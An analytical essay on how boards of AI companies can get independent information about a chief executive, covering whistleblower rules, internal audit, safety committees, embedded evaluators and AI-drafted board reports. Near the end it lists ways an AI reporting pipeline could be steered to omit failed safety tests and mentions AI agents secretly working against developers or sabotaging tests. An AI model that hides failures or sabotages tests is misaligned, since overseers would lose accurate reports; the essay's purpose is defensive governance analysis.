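Suppose a manager is bad at the job. The team succeeds 50% of the time with a good worker and 30% of the time with a bad one, and the manager keeps the job if the team succeeds and top management does not hear that the worker is better than the manager. If workers cannot speak to top management, the manager's chance of keeping the job is the same as the team's chance of success, so the manager tries to hire a good worker. If a good worker's message gets through half the time, the manager's chance of keeping the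 job with a good worker falls to 25%, and a bad worker is the safer choice at 30%. Leaving aside the effort of recruiting, the manager switches to bad workers once the message gets through more than 40% of the time, because (1 − 0.4) × 50% = 30%.

The company may do best with complete openness, no openness or something in between, depending on the numbers. Friebel and Raith predict in a 2001 draft that companies will restrict communication more when they find it hard to monitor managers' hiring decisions. They also cite a survey of 305 companies in which only 9% let subordinates appraise their managers, a practice that can provoke retaliation.

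The model has three parties (top management, a manager and a worker), but a chief executive may fear a talented deputy for the same reason. If directors get to know the deputy well, they have a replacement ready. The chief executive might respond by hiring weaker deputies, or ones too loyal to say anything useful. The board can make this harder by taking part in senior appointments. In the model, severance pay can also help, because it makes a manager less afraid of being replaced. Severance should reassure an ordinary chief executive, but probably not one who wants control for its own sake.

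Direct access can also harm a company in ways the model leaves out. An executive who has lost an argument about strategy may appeal to a director, who may then start giving instructions. An executive who wants the top job has a motive to make the chief executive look bad, though what they report may still be true. Employees also pass on rumours, as Ilya Sutskever's memo to OpenAI's directors showed. Even complaints made through a formal channel are often not substantiated. Nestlé says it substantiated 20% of the 3,218 calls and messages its hotline handled in 2024, according to HR Acuity's *Sex Scandals, Accounting Fraud, It’s All Showing Up on the Corporate Hotline*. An unsubstantiated complaint can still be true, as Nestlé's first inquiry into Laurent Freixe shows, but directors who believed everything they heard would often be wrong.

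### The letters to the Barclays board

In June 2016 a director of the British bank Barclays received a letter signed "John Q. Public". The writer claimed to be a long-term shareholder and complained about the hiring of a senior employee, and about the role the chief executive, Jes Staley, had played in dealing with concerns about that person at a previous employer. According to the letter, other directors were getting copies, but Staley was not. The *Final Notice* (2018) from the PRA, the regulator that supervises British banks, explains why it fined Staley and describes what happened next.

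Staley had a copy within two days and gave the board his account of the hiring the same day. He also emailed the letter to a friend outside the bank. A second letter, apparently from employees, arrived in New York. On June 28 Staley asked the bank's security department to find out who had written the first one. The next day senior colleagues, including the heads of compliance and legal affairs, told him to stay out of the matter and not to try to identify the authors. Staley agreed, and the security staff stopped looking.

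On July 8 the compliance department told Staley by phone that the allegations about recruitment seemed unsubstantiated, and that it would not try to identify an author in these circumstances. Staley said he took this to mean that the bank no longer considered the first letter a whistleblower's report. Three days after the call, he told the security department that he had clearance to go ahead. The department's contacts in the United States found out when and where the sender had bought the postage, and what it cost. Security staff then tried and failed to get video of the purchase, and the search ended in early August. The board learned of it in early 2017.

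The PRA found that Staley had acted without due skill and care, rather than dishonestly. It and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's other main financial regulator, together fined him about £642,000, or 14% of a year's pay. The FCA said the fine would have been £917,800 if he had not settled early. New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Barclays Fined by New York After CEO Tried to Find Whistleblower* (2018). Staley remained chief executive until 2021. In a separate matter, the FCA later banned him from senior roles in finance over a misleading letter about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, and a tribunal left the ban in place, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025).

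Barclays had a sensible policy, and its compliance and legal staff gave the right advice. Staley got around them by going to another department that took his word. The bank also sent him monthly summaries of whistleblowing cases, and the one he received on July 5 listed the investigations into both letters. A more careful chief executive might have found the author without the board knowing.

Regulators responded by requiring Barclays to report to them every year on any whistleblowing case that involved a senior manager and any attempt by the bank to identify an anonymous whistleblower, according to the Bank of England. These requirements lasted until the end of 2020. Other boards could ask for the same information. They could also forbid the security department from tracing the author of any complaint unless the chair of the audit committee has confirmed the order in person.

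### Rules for direct contact

Meeting employees on a fixed rota protects those who talk to directors. Suppose two outside directors meet 24 employees a year, half chosen for the posts they hold and half at random. If one employee reports something alarming, the chief executive cannot tell from the calendar who it was. If directors met employees only after a complaint, the chief executive would know from the first meeting who had complained.

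Directors should ask questions but not give orders, so that employees can't use the meetings to overturn ordinary decisions. When an employee makes a serious claim, directors should write down whether the employee saw the events or heard about them, and ask which record would confirm the claim. They can then use their right of inspection to get that record, preferably as part of a larger request that doesn't point to the employee.

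The chief executive should know about the meetings. Sharpe suggests telling the chief executive about each one afterwards, which lets employees speak first and keeps the chief executive from feeling plotted against. This works for a conversation about a late product. If an employee has accused the chief executive of something serious, the board should secure the evidence before disclosing the meeting, but still ask for the chief executive's side before it acts. The board could give the chief executive a quarterly list of everyone the directors met, without details of what they said, so that such a conversation doesn't stand out from the others.

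These rules are also awkward to introduce, because a director who asks for private meetings at a company that has never held them seems to be accusing somebody. Sharpe therefore favours a legal requirement or an industry code, so that directors do not have to justify the request. A board can get much the same benefit by adopting the rules when it appoints a new chief executive, because nobody will then take them as an accusation.

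### What AI companies let their staff say

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to the shares, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained such a provision. OpenAI released most former employees from the agreements. People who have just left a company are among a board's best sources because they know a lot and no longer fear being fired, but these agreements gave them a new reason to stay quiet.

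A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using such agreements and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

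California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made part of this request law. Large AI developers must let certain employees report anonymously if they believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the act does not require the company to share them with that person.

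Under this rule, Barclays would not have had to send Staley the summary that listed the letters about him. But the exception only removes the duty to share a report with the accused officer and doesn't expressly forbid sharing it. The act also doesn't specify who receives the reports first, so a company could choose a lawyer who works for the chief executive. And a report made just after one quarterly update may take three months to reach the directors, and the company may have released the model by then.

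The act protects fewer people and covers fewer dangers than a worried board would want. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant who notices payments for a secret project, or an engineer on another team, would have to rely on more general laws. The act bans retaliation for reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee and certain colleagues. It does not name outside directors, and a company could argue that a single director has no authority over staff.

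The act's definition of catastrophic risk is also poorly suited to a chief executive's misuse of a model. It covers a model that helps to make weapons of mass destruction, escapes the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. A chief executive who secretly used an obedient model to gain power might be supervising it closely, so the last category might not apply. An employee who knew of this might instead have to report that the company had made a false statement about its risks, which the act also prohibits.

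Whistleblower protections vary elsewhere. When SB 53 took effect, no US federal law specifically protected AI company staff. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report AI security weaknesses and dangers as well as violations of law. New York's RAISE Act, a 2025 law on AI safety, has no whistleblower rules, but the state's general labour law protects employees, former employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The European Union's AI Act extended the bloc's whistleblower protections to cover reports of breaches of the act, starting in August 2026.

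AI companies also have their own policies on raising concerns. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, and staff can report anonymously through a hotline. Under Anthropic's safety policy from the same month, staff could report breaches anonymously to the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic promised a way to reach board members if the report was about that officer, but the policy did not mention a separate route for reports about the chief executive. A board reviewing such a policy could first ask who would open a report accusing the chief executive, and who can fire the person who opens it.

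### When the people who would warn the board leave

Several people who might have informed a board have recently left their companies and criticized them publicly. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who was in charge of writing OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and described the company's culture as "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was improving its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, called on employees who put safety first to leave the companies building the most advanced AI.

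None of this shows that either board was misled, because an employee can disagree with a company's whole strategy without knowing anything its directors don't. But the departures matter to a board that relies on staff to warn it of danger, since the people who leave over safety are probably also the ones most willing to report a problem.

Suppose 20 employees know about a concealed danger. Ten each have a 20% chance of telling the board, and the other ten each have a 2% chance. If they decide independently, the board has a 91% chance of hearing from at least one of them. If the ten more willing employees resign before they learn of the danger, the chance falls to 18%. If the other ten resign instead, it falls only to 89%. A board that looks only at total staff turnover would see no difference between these two cases.

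Bengio's advice could still be right. Public resignations can alert governments and voters, and a safety researcher whom management ignores may do more good elsewhere. Staff who stay may also make a company look safer than it is. But a mass departure would deprive the board of many informants at once, at a time when AI systems are taking over work that employees used to see. Directors who need these informants therefore have to give them a reason to stay, by showing them that a warning to the board can change a decision.

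When a safety employee resigns, an outside director should offer to talk to them before they sign any exit agreement. The employee can tell a director confidential details that they could not put in a public letter, such as which test result management left out of a report. Someone who leads the writing of a safety report, as Robinson did, knows what was in the earlier drafts. The board should also ask a few of the employee's former colleagues the same questions, since they may know just as much and have said nothing because nobody asked.

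## Do auditors, safety committees and outside assessors give AI company boards an independent view?

Employees can resign or keep quiet, so a board also needs people whose regular job is to check the company's safety work and report what they find. AI companies have several candidates for this role, including internal auditors, a safety committee at OpenAI, a trust at Anthropic that appoints directors, and outside researchers who work inside a company for weeks or months.

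An auditor, safety committee or outside assessor can protect a board against a dangerous chief executive only if it is an independent channel, meaning a source whose content, timing and survival do not depend on the chief executive or on another source the board already uses. To test for this, it helps to ask who appoints and pays the body, what it may see, whom it reports to, who can edit what it writes, and who can end the arrangement. One bad answer can be enough to undermine its independence. For example, an auditor appointed by the board will learn little if the chief executive decides which records to open.

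Boards can easily overlook whether the bodies that report to them rely on the same sources. Suppose three bodies would each notice a concealed danger half the time. If they work from separate evidence, the board has an 88% chance of hearing about the danger from at least one of them. If all three rely on the same safety log, and the chief executive has kept the danger out of it, they will all miss it and the board will receive three reassuring reports instead of one.

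### Internal audit

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) makes the main case for bringing internal audit to AI companies. In Schuett's arrangement, product teams are responsible for the risks, and specialists in areas such as security and compliance advise and challenge them. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board, usually through its audit committee. For example, if an AI company's safety team ran 200 tests on a model, an auditor would ask whether they were the right tests, whether anybody had changed the pass mark, and whether the board paper matched the results.

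Schuett expects internal auditors to find practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He concedes that they would slow the company down, that their work is only as good as the individuals doing it, and that senior management can capture them. If the chief executive has something to hide, the most serious of these problems is capture, which is the danger in Tirole's model.

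*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three things auditors could examine: the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls and logs), and the company's governance, including who can approve a release or override a safeguard. Gomez and colleagues think model audits give the most direct evidence of dangerous capabilities, but these audits are expensive and soon out of date. Governance audits cost less, need few AI specialists and stay valid for longer.

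A board worried about its chief executive has another reason to start with governance. An auditor doesn't need to understand how the model works to find out whether the chief executive can skip a release check or switch off a log, so the shortage of independent AI experts is less of an obstacle.

Gomez and colleagues cite figures that put major model releases about 110 days apart, so an auditor who visits once a year would miss about three releases between visits. They note that in-house auditors may lack independence, while outside auditors create more risk of leaks. They see advantages in an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists and gives each only the access they need. The head of audit proposes a plan of work and the board approves it, which gives directors a regular chance to add a subject that the chief executive would rather leave out.

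Many leading developers have committed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which already requires something similar. Companies must make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage the most serious risks, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body, but the companies can choose who makes the assessment.

Outsiders can't easily tell which AI developers now have internal auditors who do this work. Gomez and colleagues found that the companies obtained security certificates and commissioned outside tests of particular models and safeguards. They found little evidence that anyone was checking governance, or whether companies followed their own safety policies. A developer that goes public may have to set up an internal audit unit, since the New York Stock Exchange requires one, but the unit could spend all its time on the accounts.

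### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee can also require changes to safety procedures. It has these powers under a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors.

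OpenAI's safety committee has to know about a danger before it can use its power to halt a release. Under OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can intervene, but if it relies on the advisory group's account, a chief executive who influences that group can avoid a halt by giving the committee no reason to investigate. The power to halt releases also doesn't cover a model that the chief executive uses privately and never releases, though the committee's authority over safety procedures might.

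Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the commercial company. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, worries that the prospect of profit could dazzle them. Directors on both boards can also carry information from one to the other, but they may bring the foundation the same management presentation they heard at the company.

Two members of the foundation's board are further removed from the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, does not sit on the commercial board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the commercial board. He is well placed to notice if the two boards are told different things about the same model. But an observer does not have a director's right to inspect the commercial company's records, so he may see mainly what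 management has prepared. Outsiders cannot judge how well any of this works because, as Aprill points out, OpenAI does not have to make much of it public.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. According to Stokel-Walker, the trustees can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders, among them the chief executive, Dario Amodei, hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Founders with that many votes could replace the entire board at most companies, but a majority of Anthropic's directors can challenge Amodei without risking their seats in a shareholder vote.

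The trustees have less direct access to the facts than the directors do. They have to judge whether four directors supervise the chief executive well, and those directors get most of their information from the chief executive's staff. Delaware's right of inspection for directors does not cover the trustees, although it does cover the directors they appoint. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it promised the trustees notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company, which might tell them about a merger but not about a suppressed test result.

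One way the trustees can get a second opinion is to request an outside review of the risk reports in which Anthropic sets out the dangers of its models. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they had not requested one for the August 2026 report, and he thought they should next time. Anthropic arranged outside reviews of that report, but management chose the reviewers. If the trustees requested their own review, they could tell the reviewer what to examine.

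Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character, and the founders helped choose the first ones. Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Frazier did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. If there is none, the four directors could learn about such a release only after it happened.

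### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

Directors at the other large US developers are in some ways worse placed. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, so bad news about a model has to get past DeepMind's managers and then Alphabet's before it reaches the board. Alphabet's directors also have to oversee search, advertising and cloud computing. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and controlling shareholder, and could replace any director who pressed him too hard.

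Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI took part in a pilot by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not take part. The assessment covered a single month, so directors would need further assessments to learn about later models.

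### Outsiders inside the company

Until this autumn, AI companies closely controlled what outside evaluators could publish about them. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the results before publication. Anthropic had similar control over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It could veto the review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing. The reviewers had also seen only the internal version of the risk report, so they could criticise its reasoning but not check it against the company's records.

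Anthropic has since loosened its terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that an embedded METR team now has employee-like access. Anthropic supplies the team's six members with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that Anthropic did so and whether the redacted material was important to the findings.

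Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers, while Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

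Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, but the point about withdrawal still holds because the access is voluntary. An assessor who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. But METR accepts no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and it has criticised the company's reports more than once.

OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, which it calls embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail about the conditions. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, selected safety evaluations and a large number of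 transcripts. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it warns that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If only one employee tells Apollo about a problem, and the problem left no record, it is therefore unlikely to appear in Apollo's public report.

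Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought its role resembled contract work. He welcomed the programme but said it fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Many safety researchers agreed, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

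| Body | Who appoints and pays it? | What may it see? | To whom does it report? | Who can edit its findings? | Who can end the arrangement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit, as Schuett and Gomez describe it | The company pays; the board should choose the head | In principle, everything | The board, usually through the audit committee | Nobody, if management has not captured it | The board, or the chief executive if the board lets him or her dismiss the head |
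| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board | Transluce's full findings, and what OpenAI gives it | The foundation's board, to which its members belong | It makes decisions instead of writing assessments | The foundation, though the agreement with California should make this hard |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The founders helped to choose the first trustees | Notice of some major changes, and any outside review it requests | Nobody; it appoints four directors | It makes appointments instead of writing assessments | Several parties would have to agree to a change |
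| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invited it and pays no fee | Roughly what an employee may see | The public | Anthropic can redact but not veto | Anthropic |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI approves its staff and pays no fee | A few models and selected evaluations | The public and the Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI can request redactions, but not in the committee's copy | It ends after six weeks unless OpenAI agrees to more |

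Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This could help directors a good deal, because they would know what specific information was missing and could ask management why, or use their own right of inspection to get it.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports on how dangerous it thinks its models are. METR has reviewed several, and its reviews are the best available evidence of what an outside reviewer adds.

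In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic had relied heavily on a survey of its own staff, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Only 16 people took part, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, so each answer was worth about 6% of the result. Directors who read only the survey's headline result could not have noticed the mistake.

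In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but, in its view, not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also read the private version, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

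The difference between 1.97 and two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause of the increase. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

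METR published this review on November 5. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not observations of current models. METR's work may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic did not give that as its reason.

"Less than two" has the same defect as the green mark in the invented example of the 200 safety runs. It is true of both 1.1 and 1.97, so readers cannot tell how close the company is to its limit. But METR did not find that Anthropic had lied, and its own estimate was uncertain. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company's data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024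 and October 2025. However, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a figure of 1.3 or three would not have surprised them.

METR showed that Anthropic had expressed less doubt in public than in private. METR could show this only because it had both versions. Nobody outside Anthropic knows which version the directors read, so the episode does not show that the board was misled.

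The review also came late, about 12 weeks after the risk report. That is long enough for an average S&P 500 board to have met once or twice and for a fast-moving company to be close to its next release. An embedded assessor would be more useful to directors if they could hear its preliminary doubts before approving anything.

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. In early December, the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked for the full report. Anthropic declined. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) then requested a confidential copy.

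Anthropic's directors should find it much easier to get METR's full text. METR had to show it to the company for redaction, so it is presumably a corporate record that any director can demand. A director who reads only the public version gains little from METR's access.

### Who would examine the chief executive?

Of these assessors, only Transluce clearly has a direct channel to directors. It will give the Safety and Security Committee its complete findings, and can take a dispute over access or redactions to the committee if talks with executives fail. Directors can read METR's public reports on Anthropic, but a public report is a poor way to give them a confidential warning about the chief executive.

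The assessors' announced tasks do not include examining the chief executive's behaviour. At OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest training run of one kind, and Transluce will review the company's tests of models. Apollo will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers' intentions. A model might pass Apollo's tests while secretly serving the chief executive, if its developers intended that.

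METR's role at Anthropic comes closer to providing an independent view. In the pledge that Gyges quotes, Amodei said that embedded assessors should verify whether a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, and should report incidents. If the chief executive ordered staff to skip a required test, METR could reasonably consider that within its remit. It would have less reason to investigate a plan that broke no written commitment. The chief executive also has influence over the staff who decide what to redact and whether METR stays.

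Employee-like access at least gives an assessor a chance of finding something by accident. Someone who uses the company's internal tools every day might come across a model missing from the official list, or a large amount of computing power with no stated purpose. Transluce's staff probably would not, because OpenAI decides which models they see, and a dangerous chief executive would leave out the important one.

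Internal auditors are best suited to examining the chief executive, because an ordinary audit of governance covers overrides and release decisions. The board could order such an audit every quarter and have the auditors list each time an executive overrode a safeguard, along with every model and large block of computing power that staff kept outside the normal controls. The auditors should compile the list from system records, not from executives' answers.

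A board that uses embedded assessors could hire them itself, through a committee of outside directors. The committee would receive the full findings at the same time as management, and nobody could refuse the assessors access or end their contract without the committee's consent. The assessors would still need the chief executive's staff to open accounts and explain the systems, so the chief executive could slow them down, but the assessors would tell the committee about each delay.

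## What happens when the chief executive controls the AI systems that write the board's reports?

Directors, auditors and outside assessors depend on documents, and AI systems now draft, shorten or filter many of them. According to Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*, 82% of 104 surveyed directors of US public companies had used generative AI in their board work during the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025. About 30% had used it to summarise board papers. Morrison (2026), in *AI*, lists learning about unfamiliar technical topics among the most common uses. At an AI company, a director who uses AI to learn about such topics may be asking the company's own product to explain the company's risks.

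OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026) puts the share of directors using AI even higher, at 92%, though OnBoard sells software to boards. *AI is in Norwegian boardrooms*, from NHH, a Norwegian business school with no such product, reports that three in four of 777 board members use AI in some form.

Companies know little about how their directors use AI. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) surveyed company secretaries and other governance staff in March and April. At 47% of the public companies, management did not expressly support the use of AI in board work. Of the respondents, 71% did not know whether their directors had used it for meetings, and only 8% said their company expected anyone to check the AI's output for accuracy. Many directors are presumably using their own accounts. That puts confidential papers at risk, but it also means the chief executive can't see the directors'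 questions or alter the answers.

Comments in Deloitte's survey suggest that managers also use AI for board papers, and an adviser quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons recommends that company secretaries use it to summarise long papers. Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, reports that executives and directors at Lloyds Banking Group use an AI agent to plan agendas and prepare analysis before important meetings. Executives elsewhere are experimenting with digital replicas of colleagues to rehearse difficult boardroom discussions. A chief executive could use replicas of the directors to test an explanation and revise it until it drew no objections.

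In the Star Entertainment case, Justice Lee accepted that directors use AI to get through their papers, but he objected to private reliance on "computer-generated distillations" without an agreed policy (Neely, 2026, *AI in the boardroom*). He wrote that technology may help directors understand, but "it cannot displace judgment" (AAP, *Warning to boards as ex-Star boss raked over the coals*). Directors who ask AI for a summary can decide how far to trust it, but they may not know when management has used AI to write the paper itself.

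### Could AI close the information gap?

Jørgensen (2026) argues in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* that AI gives directors analytical abilities that only management used to have, and so reduces management's information advantage. Courts and investors may then expect directors to know more. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells board software, but her argument has some merit. A director with time to read 120 pages of a 294-page pack can have an AI system go through all of it, compare it with last year's packs and list any measure that has disappeared. Birchall reports that a director at one company that makes many acquisitions has AI argue against every deal.

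An AI system that reads only the board pack mainly helps with the assimilation problem Sharpe described, because directors can take in more of what they receive. It helps much less with the other two problems, access and accuracy. For example, it won't find a failed test that the chief executive kept out of the pack.

AI could narrow the gap much more if directors could use it on the company's original records. A director could then ask for every safety test that failed in the past quarter and read the logs, without waiting for a department head to prepare a paper. AI companies are well suited to this because much of their work leaves a digital record. But the records have to be complete, nobody who answers to the chief executive should be able to change how the system works, and the directors have to know what to ask. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), 71% of directors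 said their boards needed stronger AI skills, and 35% listed overreliance on AI among their main worries about it.

Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors and was interviewed by Birchall, asks how anyone can test whether an algorithm's answer is right. A director can check a factual report against a few of the records behind it, but a judgment, such as whether a risk is acceptable, is much harder to test this way.

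### From the test log to the board paper

In the earlier invented example, a new model failed 12 of 200 safety runs, and nine of those failures came in the 20 runs where it had access to the company's own systems. Suppose AI now does most of the reporting. The test software records each run in a log. One AI agent sorts the results, another drafts a summary, and a third shortens it for the board pack. A manager approves the final version. A chief executive who controls these systems can influence the report at six points.

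| Point of control | What a chief executive could do | What a director could check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Keep the 20 runs with access to company systems in a folder the AI cannot open | Whether the number of runs in the report matches the number in the test software |
| Instructions | Have the system leave out problems that already have an agreed fix | The full instructions, including earlier versions |
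| Choice of model | Replace a model whose drafts stress the failures | When the model last changed, and what the old one writes from the same log |
| Further training | Train the model on past board papers that senior managers liked | Which examples the company used, and who chose them |
| Selection among drafts | Order many drafts and send the mildest | How many drafts there were, and what a few of the rejected ones contain |
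| The record of all this | Have the logs deleted after 30 days | Whether anyone outside management keeps a copy |

A report can omit the nine failures without containing a false sentence. If each draft independently has a 10% chance of omitting them, and the system writes 20 drafts, there is an 88% chance that at least one omits them. The manager who picks that draft can truthfully say that nobody asked for the omission.

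Each choice in the table can have an innocent explanation. Companies restrict access to data for security and change models to save money. The instruction about agreed fixes sounds like good editing. A director should therefore look at when each change happened. The director should ask about a new model or instruction introduced in the week after a bad test result, but probably doesn't need to ask about a change the company planned months earlier.

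### What AI summaries miss when nobody interferes

AI summaries also leave things out by accident. In a small trial in early 2024, ASIC asked assessors to score human and AI summaries of submissions to a parliamentary inquiry without telling them which was which. The human summaries scored 81% and the AI summaries 47%. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared thousands of AI summaries with the original scientific papers. The AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to state a finding more broadly than the evidence allowed. A board paper with the same fault might shorten "safe in the conditions we tested" to "safe".

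Current models are much better than those older ones. But most of the work of writing a board paper is picking out the key findings, and even a good model can get that wrong.

An AI summary can leave out something serious without anyone intending it, so a chief executive who did intend the omission can blame the software. A board can test this excuse by having the system produce the same report several times from the same log. If the omission appears in every version but disappears when someone removes a particular instruction, it is unlikely to be an accident, and the board couldn't run this test on a department head who wrote the report. Models also tend to favor their own output, so it is unwise to have the same model write a report and check it.

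### One instruction and fewer witnesses

A chief executive who wants human staff to soften bad news has to influence many people, and some of them may object or tell others. If an AI system writes the reports, one change to its instructions can alter every report the company produces from then on. Because one system writes them all, the reports also agree with one another, so directors may not see the conflicts they can sometimes notice between papers written separately by finance and safety staff.

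AI is also taking over the work through which employees used to learn about problems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the companies have disclosed. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. AI led 26% of its research and development work that month, up from less than 1% in February. Its monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week as possibly harmful, and staff read about 50 of them. Agents also summarise and filter the results of tests on new models. People still make the final decisions about releases, but increasingly from material that AI has selected.

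Suppose five employees used to handle a bad test result on its way to the board, and each had a 20% chance of warning a director if the result disappeared. The board had a 67% chance of being warned. If AI does the work of four of them, the chance falls to 20%.

Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly that the AI systems themselves will have harmful goals and sabotage the tests. In that case, a false report could deceive the chief executive as well as the board, so directors who find one should ask who or what produced it before they accuse anyone.

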